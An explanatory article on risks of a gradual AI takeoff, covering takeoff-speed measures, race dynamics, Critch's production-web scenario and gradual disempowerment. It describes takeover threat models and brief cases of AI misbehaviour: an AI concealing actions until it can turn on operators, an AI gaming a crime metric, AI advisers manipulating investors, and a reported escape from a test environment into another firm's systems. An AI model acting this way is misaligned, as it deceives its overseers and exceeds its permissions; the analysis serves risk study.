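# Risks of a gradual AI takeoff: competition, conflict and selection among many actors

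## What a gradual AI takeoff is and why it has risks of its own

An AI *takeoff* is the transition from AI that has little influence on the world to AI that has overwhelming influence. A *gradual takeoff* (also called "soft" or "slow") takes years and involves many firms and states. It leads to *transformative AI*, which changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A *fast takeoff* is a jump from modest to overwhelming capability within days to months, usually inside a single project.

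A gradual AI takeoff gives people years to correct mistakes, while a fast one gives them almost no time. Many researchers count this as good news, but during those years competition can push rival firms to weaken each other's precautions, and states can fight over which of them will dominate. Organisations that have stopped serving people can also outgrow those that still do. Some of these problems can arise even if no AI system disobeys the people in charge of it.

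### Measuring the speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known scale in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His takeoff begins when machines reach roughly human-level intelligence and ends at superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people. A fast takeoff covers that distance in minutes to days, a moderate one in months or years, a slow one in decades or centuries. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* adds that the speed affects which responses are feasible, and it is easy to see why: nobody drafts a law or negotiates a treaty in an afternoon. Bostrom also gives a formula for the pace:

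rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the AI starts to supply the effort itself, optimization power grows along with its intelligence, and improvement keeps accelerating unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly.

A transition of a few years is "moderate" on this scale, but many people now call it "slow", following Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the degree to which an AI system pursues what its owners, or people in general, want). Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* defined a slow takeoff by economic growth instead of elapsed time. Under this definition, which AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) sets out, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete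 four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the present rate. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would therefore bring a boom without modern precedent before growth reached 100% a year.

Christiano expects a gradual takeoff because lesser versions of a technology tend to come first. He thinks that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a very powerful one that is already worth a great deal. He contrasts this with a world in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without passing through 30% (discussed in Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

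"Slow" is a slightly misleading word for the takeoff he describes, since he expects AI to upend the world before superintelligence arrives. A gradual change can also be steep. The essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to Mount Everest, where every point is only a little higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but skiing down is still very dangerous. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

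### What past growth looks like on this test

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked whether anything faster than Christiano's slow takeoff would be unprecedented. It generalised the test by checking whether every doubling of the world economy in *n* years had followed an earlier doubling in 4*n* years or less. It used the estimates of gross world product on Wikipedia, most of which come from the economist J. Bradford DeLong.

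AI Impacts found two exceptions. Between 4000 and 3000 BC output doubled in 1,000 years, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC it doubled in 6,000 years, with no sign that it had previously doubled in as few as 24,000. Records from that time are sparse, but at the growth rate just before that period a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years. This exception roughly coincides with the beginning of agriculture. The 300 years after 1300 nearly qualify as a third exception. Output doubled in that time after failing to double in the previous 1,200 years, but it had doubled during an earlier stretch of 1,200 years. AI Impacts suspects this is a different sort of case anyway, because output had fallen between 1100 and 1300.

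The industrial revolution is not on the list, so by this measure it was a slow takeoff. Farming was apparently a fast one, even though it took six millennia. Fast takeoffs are therefore rare but not unheard of. The data can't support much more than that, because figures for world output in 10,000 BC are close to guesswork, and the page has a note from May 2020 warning that its spreadsheet was temporarily wrong.

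### Is output the right thing to measure?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a fast takeoff, predicts that no four-year doubling will come first. He rejects the idea that the approach of powerful AI should be visible in economic output at all. In the 2021 exchange, he said he expected the economy to grow at 5% a year until the moment when "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

He has two reasons for thinking this could happen. One is that a precursor may have most of the technology but hardly any of its effect. An hour before the first nuclear pile in Chicago went critical, it was almost critical but useless as a source of power. The other is that GDP growth depends more on institutions than on inventions. A laboratory can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designs one in an hour would add almost nothing to output.

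Humans and chimpanzees are a hard case for Christiano's view that AI will improve gradually, because their brains are similar but only humans developed advanced technology. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers optimise for it, so the usefulness of AI should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replies that steady progress may not be possible even if developers want it, and that the chimpanzee case is evidence for this. Neither argument is conclusive.

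Power can also shift before economic output changes much. European states ruled most of the Americas by 1700, more than a century before world output accelerated sharply, so world GDP figures would have shown very little sign of the shift. AI might similarly change who controls a government or an army before economic statistics show much change.

There are problems with the arithmetic too. Suppose AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper and leaves the other half alone. A fixed basket of goods then costs 55% of what it did, and the same spending buys about 1.8 times as much. Now make the first half *ten thousand* times cheaper. The basket still costs 50%, and measured output merely doubles. (How bad this is in practice depends on how often statisticians update the basket.)

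The test also conflates steep growth with sudden growth. Suppose human output grows 3% a year, AI output adds to it, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of the total then starts when AI output has roughly caught up with human output. The total has grown about 2.2-fold in the four years before that, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the total grows only about 1.7-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the takeoff counts as fast, although neither curve has a jump.

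A four-year doubling of world output would be strong evidence that a gradual takeoff was under way, but the lack of one is weak evidence that nothing is happening.

### Where the world stands at the end of 2026

The world economy is nowhere near a takeoff by Christiano's test. The International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The OECD's December outlook forecast 3.2% for 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* (2026). At 3.2% a year, output takes about 22 years to double.

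Growth fell between the two years despite a boom in AI investment, because war in the Middle East drove up the price of oil. AI affects these forecasts mostly through the money invested in it, rather than through the work it does. The IMF raised its forecasts for countries that build AI infrastructure and especially for those that supply the hardware, such as South Korea and Malaysia.

The OECD thinks AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). Even if the full 0.6 points were added to present growth, the world economy would still take 18 to 19 years to double, compared with 22 now.

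Measures of AI itself suggest much faster change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, finds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that AI systems score too well for the test to tell them apart. It also reports that forecasts tied to specific capability thresholds for general AI have moved from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025. Forecasts are opinions, and test scores can overstate the ability of a system that has seen the questions in training, but it would still be hard to guess from world GDP that AI was changing this fast.

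### Speed, spread and number of actors

Part of the gap exists because AI's capabilities can advance quickly while its use spreads slowly through the economy. Fewer than 10% of people use AI for work every day, the OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, said when presenting the December outlook, and most firms that have adopted it have not reorganised their processes around it.

Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about AI timelines to confusion between technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. (Language models did the primary drafting of their review, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) They cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Both estimates are from 2023 and are now dated, but the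 69-year gap between them is striking. Wording alone can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years, so wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Neither kind of speed determines how many actors hold the technology. Capability could jump overnight in ten laboratories because researchers at all ten had read the same paper, or it could rise slowly for twenty years inside one government programme. A world is *multipolar* if no single actor, human or AI, can impose its will on all the others. AI development has been multipolar so far. For example, the three models that drafted the RAND review came from three competing companies.

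A takeoff can be called gradual because AI capability grows slowly, because AI spreads slowly, or because many actors are involved. Slow growth gives engineers time to study their systems, and slow spread gives workers and legislators time to adapt. Having many actors guarantees neither, and it causes most of the risks specific to gradual takeoffs.

### How competition does harm without anyone intending it

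In this example, two AI firms, A and B, can each be careful (test thoroughly, release late) or hasty. The first number in each cell is firm A's payoff and the second is firm B's.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is hasty** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A does better by being hasty. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if B is hasty. The same reasoning applies to B, so both firms rush and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by being careful. This is a *collective action problem*, in which each actor gains by doing what leaves all of them worse off. Sarma and colleagues describe a current example. Everyone would benefit from knowing how far AI has automated AI research, but any one laboratory may be reluctant to measure and share this alone, for fear of competitors, regulators and bad publicity.

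The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. If rushing ahead of a careful rival were worth only 2, two careful firms would have no reason to change course, although each would still rush if it *expected* the other to. Much of the argument about AI races is over which of these tables describes the developers' situation, though neither applies to a project with no rivals.

The table covers firms that make choices, but *selection pressure* doesn't depend on choice. It is any condition that makes some kinds of firm, state or AI system spread faster than others. For example, tomato varieties that survive a long lorry journey reach more supermarket shelves than varieties that taste good, so growers plant more of them, and shoppers end up with bland tomatoes even though nobody asked for them. Selection takes time. If a type of firm starts with 1% of a market and doubles in size every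 year while the rest of the market stays the same size, it has more than half of the market after seven years. Selection therefore has plenty of time to act in a takeoff that lasts a decade, but hardly any in one that lasts a week.

Some processes of this sort have an *attractor*, a state that the process tends toward from many different starting points and that is hard to leave. For example, at a concert with seats, a few people near the front stand up to see better. The people behind them then have to stand too, and soon everyone is standing, less comfortable and with much the same view as before. It hardly matters who stood up first, and anyone who sits down again can't see the stage.

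### Six views of where it leads

Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about what to expect. Optimists think a gradual transition is safer because people can find and fix mistakes while they are still small. Others think competition will lead people to hand control of the economy and the state to AI through a series of replacements that each look sensible, without any AI revolt. Some go further and expect unchecked competition to produce a future that almost nobody would have chosen. A more immediate fear is that developers racing each other will grow careless and release systems they do not understand. Scholars of war worry that states that see power shifting toward a rival will go to war before the shift is complete. And some doubt that the world will stay multipolar, since even gradual growth can end with one winner.

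## The view that a gradual transition is the safer one

The case for gradual change starts from Christiano's prediction that weaker AI will upend the world before very powerful AI exists. If he is right, AI will have larger effects sooner in a slower takeoff. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his guess that AI will be able to produce economic growth of about 50% a year before it can produce 100%.

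People who expect a fast takeoff tend to imagine a world much like that of 2018, except that one project is about to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to take control of the world if it chose to. In the world Christiano imagined, by the time anyone reached that point, everyone would see that AI matters, researchers would have tried several approaches to safety, and policymakers would have had time to react. He did not think this made the transition safe, since it would still take only a few years and "we could easily drop the ball unless we prepare in advance". He also gave a fast takeoff a probability of about 30%.

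Yudkowsky complained in their 2021 exchange that "sooner" is misleading. The effects come sooner relative to superintelligence, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so the effects may come at a later date. Early warning makes a good response possible, but Yudkowsky also doubted that an alarmed world would respond sensibly. He gave Covid as an example. Everyone noticed the pandemic, but rich countries did not scramble to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses.

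### Why small steps should help

The most basic reason for optimism about a gradual transition is that each new system resembles the last one. Developers who have tested one AI system thoroughly have a fair idea of what can go wrong with a slightly better one, but much less idea of what can go wrong with a far better one. If the slightly better system does something strange, only a few changes could be responsible.

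Gradual change should also mean that failures appear while they are still small. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They note that organisations rarely trust a new system with important decisions until it has done well with unimportant ones. If a robot is told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible and steals them, its owners will switch it off and redesign it rather than put it in charge of a factory.

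A real example is the tool that the software firm Epic made to predict sepsis in hospital patients. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Hospitals discovered a fault that testing had missed. (The failure was "small" only by comparison with a global catastrophe, of course. The missed cases were real patients.)

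Institutions can learn from failures of this size. Rules that curb trading, for example, are much easier to write after a crash. The Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, led to new ones, including circuit breakers that halt a market when prices move too fast.

Weaker AI can also help people deal with stronger AI. If today's systems are safe and can help researchers make a slightly better system safe, that system can then help with its successor, and so on. This works only if checking safety research is much easier than doing it, because otherwise people would have to trust the AI's results without checking them. In computer security, AI is already helping defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Google has added language models to its fuzzing tools, which look for bugs by feeding software unusual inputs. They think defenders often gain more from such tools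 than attackers do, because defenders can search their own systems and fix what they find before anyone breaks in.

With many actors, the outcome doesn't depend on the competence of a single team. If one project looks dangerous, others have time to notice and put pressure on it, and they have capable AI of their own for defence. This is probably the weakest of the claimed benefits. A benevolent AI that respects human independence and scientific curiosity could still let someone else build a dangerous one. Safe systems would also have to compete successfully against unsafe ones already in use. If making a system safe reduces its capability somewhat, as it probably does, this is harder than building a safe system with no rivals.

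### Releasing AI in stages

Some developers conclude that they should release AI early and often. Releasing each version lets people discover uses and abuses as they go and gives regulators something concrete to regulate, whereas a developer that withholds its systems until it has a much better one exposes the public to the whole improvement at once. A competitor may also release a similar system a few months later, so holding one back may not keep it from the public for long.

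Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, took this further in his essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). He wrote that many people at the company thought a slow takeoff that begins soon would be safest. One reason was that delay could create a *compute overhang*, computing power that developers could use for AI but have not yet used. If governments banned large training runs for five years while chips kept improving, the first developer to resume could train a far larger system straight away, and progress would jump. Altman also thought coordination would be easier if the takeoff began soon, presumably because few companies were at the frontier.

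The strength of this argument depends on how much more useful time is during the takeoff than before it. Suppose a six-month pause now would make the takeoff three months shorter. Pausing would then be a mistake only if a month during the takeoff were worth more than two months before it. It might be, because researchers can't experiment on very powerful systems until such systems exist, and legislators mostly respond to technologies they can see. But nobody knows the ratio, and a company that earns money by releasing AI has an obvious reason to favor a high estimate. Starting early also doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. If the technology is going to jump anyway, hurrying only leaves people less time to prepare.

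### Resilience before prevention

Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change whatever developers do. They call AI a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. New methods may appear suddenly, but firms still have to turn them into products and reorganise around them. Electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, because the gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because developers could not safely let them learn from crashes.

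They want governments to put resilience ahead of nonproliferation. Resilience is a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working. Nonproliferation means limiting who can have powerful AI, for example by requiring licences or banning models that anyone can download. Fraudulent email shows why they prefer resilience. A marketer and a thief can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so its developer can't reliably block the thief without blocking the marketer too. The recipient's spam filter has a better chance of stopping the fraud, and it also works against thieves who write their own emails. Nonproliferation could also be defeated by one leaked model or one cheaper training method.

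Most of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would be useful in almost any future. The exception is making powerful models widely available. They admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend it cautiously and want policymakers to be ready to reverse the policy. But policymakers probably could not withdraw a model that millions of people have already downloaded.

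They sounded less relaxed in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They wrote that "we don't think the AI transition will be smooth by default", and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk. They still preferred resilience, partly because they thought nonproliferation could delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by only a few months. (If so, Altman's hope that a few leading companies could coordinate also looks doubtful.) But they found the American government's efforts on resilience underwhelming. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas the president can act alone to restrict AI companies, which makes restrictions tempting even if they work less well.

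Narayanan and Kapoor also narrowed their original argument by pointing out that a criminal can use AI to attack a hospital without first reorganising, as a firm must to profit much from it. Slow adoption therefore gives workers time to adapt, but it doesn't give hospitals time to secure their computers. It could even put hospitals at greater risk if they are slow to adopt AI for their own defence.

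Narayanan and Kapoor also have a slower transition in mind than Christiano does, one that takes decades rather than a few years. Factory owners would not have got far in four years with redesigning their plants for electric power, so anyone who accepts Christiano's forecast can't simply rely on Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance.

### Many small risks can add up to a large one

A gradual takeoff has more steps than a sudden one, and each of them could go wrong. If every step has the same independent probability *p* of catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe in *n* steps is

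1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each step of a gradual transition carries a 1% risk, a hundred steps carry a total risk of 63%. A single leap with a 20% risk would be much safer. To match it, each of the hundred steps would need a risk of only 0.22%. If ten developers each take a hundred steps, each step's risk would have to be about 0.02%, so extra developers add risk even though they can also help spot problems.

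The risk of each step probably won't stay constant, though. People learn from each step, which lowers the risk of the next one, but the systems also become more powerful, which raises it. This table shows the total risk over a hundred steps if the first has a risk of 1%.

| Change in risk at each step | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Falls by a tenth (1%, 0.9%, 0.81%...) | 9.5% |
| Stays the same | 63% |
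| Grows by a fiftieth (1%, 1.02%, 1.04%...) | 96% |

The case for gradual change therefore depends on people learning faster than the systems become dangerous. The total risk also depends on whether the risks at each step are independent. If the only danger is a 1% chance that everyone's method of making AI safe has a fatal flaw, then all hundred steps succeed or fail together and the total risk is just 1%.

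A run of harmless steps may make people less careful. The good record is some evidence that the next step will be safe. After fifty safe releases, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives a 1 in 52 chance of disaster on the next one. But the rule assumes that the next release is like the previous fifty, and in a takeoff each one is more capable than the last. People also stop checking things that usually work. Hardly anyone redoes a calculator's sums by hand. Similarly, an AI that was almost always right could make subtle mistakes for a long time before anyone noticed.

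A gradual takeoff has no obvious moment at which to stop and check. Physicists examined whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and scientists reviewed fears that the particle collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory, could cause a catastrophe. Both reviews concerned a definite event, and both projects went ahead after the reviews found no basis for serious concern. If each AI release is only slightly more capable than the last, no particular release seems to call for such a review.

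Even when harm does occur, people may not agree on its cause, which would make small failures much less useful. Narayanan and Kapoor compare cars with social media. Investigators can often trace a car crash to a faulty part, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still disagree about how much harm social media has done, and regulators have been slow to act.

By the time the harm is clear, stopping may do harm too. If a hospital has relied on AI for diagnosis for ten years, it may have few doctors left who can do the work without it. Switching the AI off would hurt patients right away, while the benefit would be uncertain and perhaps years away. Societies that have given up a technology mostly did so when its harm was obvious or they had little to lose.

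### When the steps stop being small

A small improvement in capability can cause a large change in behaviour. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that would act against its operators if it could get away with it. It behaves well when it can conceal only 95% of what it is doing, because it would get caught, but acts against them once it can conceal everything. The two versions are almost equally capable, yet the operators' experience with the weaker one would have reassured them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to look for signs of it. Gradual change helps only if they are right that people can detect such faults in weaker systems.

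The steps could also get bigger. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without waiting for people. He returned to this when the AI company Anthropic published data on how much of its research AI was leading. He expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every research task that anyone can specify, and he thinks this is good because it keeps them in control. A fully closed research loop, with no people in it, could remove the bottleneck, so he considers it a better target for regulation than how much computing power a developer uses.

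It is unclear how close such a loop is. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), an essay on the blog Noahpinion. The estimate relies on data that outsiders can't check. The same essay cites Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who fitted an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which would make runaway improvement less likely.

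Faster steps leave less time to respond to each one. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. They recommend choosing in advance what will trigger a reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. There have already been early failures to learn from. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one from July 2026, in which the company's models escaped a test environment and broke into another firm's systems. A gradual takeoff is safer only if people act on such failures before the next step, while stopping is still a realistic option.

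## The view that competition pushes people out of control without any AI revolt

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a world that slowly loses the ability to recognise failures, and so to act on them. In the first of its two parts, no AI attacks anyone. AI systems pursue roughly the targets that people set for them, and most people get richer for a while, but people's wishes for the future gradually stop having much effect on it.

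### Easy targets and hard ones

Christiano expects machine learning to help far more with tasks whose results can be measured quickly than with other tasks, because it is largely trial and error on an enormous scale. For example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a thousand messages on people like Bob and send him whichever works best. This method is much less useful for helping Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Similarly, Christiano expects machine learning to be better at reducing reported crime than at reducing crime, and better at increasing people's wealth on paper than at increasing what they actually control.

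Organisations already pursue what they can measure. Christiano thinks AI will make them so good at this that the measures stop tracking what they were meant to represent. In his scenario, a firm that maximises profit serves its customers at first but eventually manipulates them. A police force finds that it can hide its failures and discourage complaints. Investors own shares that keep rising in value and occasionally try to do good with the money, but their advisers only manipulate them into thinking they have.

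People would notice and fix some of this. One commenter on the essay imagined an AI that is told to reduce crime and lengthens the crime-reporting form so that fewer crimes are reported. Someone soon works out why the figures have improved, and engineers forbid the trick. The commenter found this fairly reassuring, since the system would need many such corrections before it found a trick that nobody noticed. But engineers can forbid only the tricks they notice, so the tricks they miss would remain. Christiano expects the fixes to eventually become too complicated for people, who then hand that work to AI that also pursues something easy to measure.

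There is no single day when things go wrong. Many people sense a problem, but their campaigns for reform mostly target the wrong things. Better-informed people disagree in good faith, because a company using AI to get round the public interest looks a lot like one using lobbyists. A worried government could wait if it had no rivals, but a country that slows down to think would quickly fall behind the others economically and militarily.

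Carl Shulman, who also studies AI risk, doubted that the world would stay in this condition for long. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to improve alignment and undo most of the damage, and that people who could no longer undo the damage would soon lose almost everything else. Christiano partly agreed. He conceded that the first part of his essay was misleading about timing, and that perhaps a year might pass between people losing the ability to steer and an outright AI takeover, the subject of the second part. He had focused on the earlier stage because it was the last in which people could still have done something.

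He also thought people would more likely than not align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe, and the essay is about what happens if they don't.

### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch put less weight on badly chosen targets and more on competition between the firms that use AI. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) introduces the term *robust agent-agnostic process* for the kind of process he had in mind. Such a process tends to reach the same outcome even if something disturbs it, and regardless of which participants carry out which steps.

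Critch gives the everyday example of a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, she catches up. Whoever is in front chooses the route, and it doesn't matter much who that is. Anyone who wants to keep one friend away may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going. Critch suspects that AI is similar, and that changing the conditions under which firms compete could be easier than fixing or shutting down firms or systems one at a time.

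His main story, the "production web", begins with an algorithm that combines language and planning. Rival software companies use it to build management assistants, which analyze a firm's cash flow and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can run their teams and even settle quarrels. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so other firms automate too, sometimes up to the chief executive.

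The most automated firms negotiate fastest, and they increasingly trade with each other. Some supply materials, buildings or power, and others have robots that can make almost anything. Together they can operate without outside input. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can also upgrade the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced nearly all of the human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

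These firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail they would have audited. Courts can't do much either, because antitrust law depends mainly on whether consumers are harmed, and consumers are getting excellent products for almost nothing. Even the firms' own boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just placating them. By the time everyone agrees that the firms are pursuing goals incompatible with human survival, their factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms gradually use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and humanity dies out.

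Critch then retold the story with some of the parts changed.

| | Managers first | Engineers first | Banks adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jobs to go | Management | Software engineering | Management |
| Next software | Engineering assistant | Management assistant | Engineering assistant |
| How the firms pay | Digital currencies | Digital currencies | Automated banks |
| What governments do | Lose track of the firms | Lose track of the firms | Demand detailed reports, then relax their rules |
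| Ending | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |

The outcome stays the same because the competitive pressure does not change. A firm gains on its rivals by removing people wherever they are the slowest part of its business, so stopping the makers of management software would only mean that engineers were removed before managers. Critch compares this pressure to a control loop, a mechanism that brings a system back on course when something disturbs it, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room.

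The version with the banks is the most instructive because governments respond. Banks automate to keep up, and governments require the firms to explain what they spend and how it benefits society. But some countries demand less explanation to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to relax their rules or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments would have to fight a civil war against the firms and everyone who relies on them.

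Critch chose what to vary, so the process may look more robust than it is. In every version the most efficient firms win and regulators fall behind, and a sceptic would want to change these assumptions. One reviewer of Critch's post pointed out that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, as factory owners did when they took decades to reorganise around electric power. The reviewer added that customers may rebel. But inefficiency only delays the outcome unless something also keeps faster newcomers out of the market. The story shows how extinction could follow from ordinary business decisions, but it gives no reason to think that extinction is likely.

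Critch doesn't think all competition of this kind is bad. He likes a proposal for private regulators to compete with each other, since competition might help them keep up with the technology. He also wrote a version of the production web scenario that unfolds over months instead of years, so he doesn't think the danger is limited to gradual takeoffs.

### Why institutions have served people so far

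In the production web, firms stop serving people once they no longer need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea from firms to all of society. The title refers to the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them.

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have served people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or taking their business elsewhere. Institutions have also needed people to do nearly all of the work and thinking, so they have had to keep enough people alive, trained and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect the second reason matters more, and that hardly anyone notices it because nobody has ever seen a society without this dependence.

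**The economy.** Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply someone with coffee because she has money, and she has money mainly because other people pay for her work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of output for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI does the work instead, most of the income goes to whoever owns or controls the AI, and firms produce what those buyers want.

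Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to other tasks, but AI may be able to do those too. Firms can copy it and run it all night without paying payroll taxes or minimum wages. Some of the damage could begin before AI can do the work, because students and employers have less reason to invest in a skill that AI will soon have. The resulting shortage of skilled people then becomes another reason to use AI.

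Wages might be a poor warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise during the first part of the transition, then collapse before AI can do everything. People might still live well afterwards from investments or state payments while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative* disempowerment. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI firms outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

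**Culture.** Ideas and customs spread from person to person, and the ones that spread best aren't always good for the people who hold them. But they have needed people to spread them, which has limited how harmful they can get. A sect that forbids its members to have children needs a steady supply of converts, and a belief that ruins whole communities tends to vanish along with them. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, an idea could keep spreading however much it harmed people.

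Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. Sydney did little harm, so the example shows only that such a pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily.

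**The state.** Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This has given even some autocrats a reason to fund schools and accept the rule of law, and in South Korea and Taiwan democracy followed about two generations later. States that get their revenue from oil depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them. With enough AI, any state could become similarly independent of its citizens. It would get its revenue from AI firms, and its automated police would never refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Governments would have reasons to replace people with AI even if they didn't want to oppress anyone, because AI officials would be cheaper and rival states would be using them. The argument depends on a close link between being needed and being well treated, which a few examples can't establish.

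### Why one institution may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state may not correct an economy that stops serving people, because influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to sway legislators and public opinion.

Protecting people in one area can also reduce their control in another. Suppose a government taxes AI firms and pays every citizen an income. This keeps people from starving, but it leaves them dependent for everything on a government that no longer relies on their taxes. If the government also protects them from manipulative AI content, officials gain power over what people read. Giving voters more direct control over the government would help with that, but it would also make manipulating voters more rewarding.

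Each rescue here leaves people with less of the influence they would need for the next one. This links three separate worries into an argument that the loss of control could be permanent, but critics also have the most room to object to this step. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse and leaving out organised opposition.

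Kulveit and colleagues recommend work of four kinds:

- **Measurement.** Statisticians could report AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, and track how many major corporate decisions AI makes. The complexity of new laws would be a rough guide to whether citizens can still follow them.
- **Limits on AI.** Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI's ownership of assets, and tax the revenue it generates to support human work.
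- **More human influence.** Democratic procedures could become faster and more representative, and AI delegates could argue for people's interests in negotiations that move too quickly for them.
- **Basic research.** Nobody has a clear picture of a society that is full of very capable AI and still under human influence, so researchers would have to work out what it means for such a society to serve people.

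They regard the limits mostly as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs, the more firms gain by dodging it, and countries that accept the cost may fall behind those that don't. They say outright that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Measurement is the most immediately useful item on the list, because it could show whether the process is happening.

The AI delegates would help only if they were loyal to the people they represented. But if developers can build loyal AI, it is hard to see why firms and governments would gradually stop serving their owners and citizens.

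### Would loyal AI let it happen?

Christiano pressed this point in 2021, in an exchange with Critch under the production web post. He asked why a company whose AI serves its shareholders would ever stop benefiting them. He argued that such a company would automate as fully as any other and trade with the same partners. Competition explains why everyone in the story produces and invests so much, but it doesn't explain what happens to the proceeds. An AI that served the shareholders would hand the proceeds over when they asked. If food and oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure them for the shareholders as the firms in the story work to secure electricity.

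One possible mechanism is that companies that spend anything on people will lose to companies that reinvest everything. Christiano thought this effect was far too weak to push people out of control. He estimated that if other people save 99% of their income and you save only 95%, your share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. He added that taxes usually move far more than that from high savers to low savers.

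His estimate was, if anything, too pessimistic. If a firm grows more slowly than the economy by a fraction *c*, then by the time the economy has grown *G*-fold, the firm has grown only *G*^(1 − *c*)-fold. It therefore keeps this fraction of its original share:

*G*^(−*c*)

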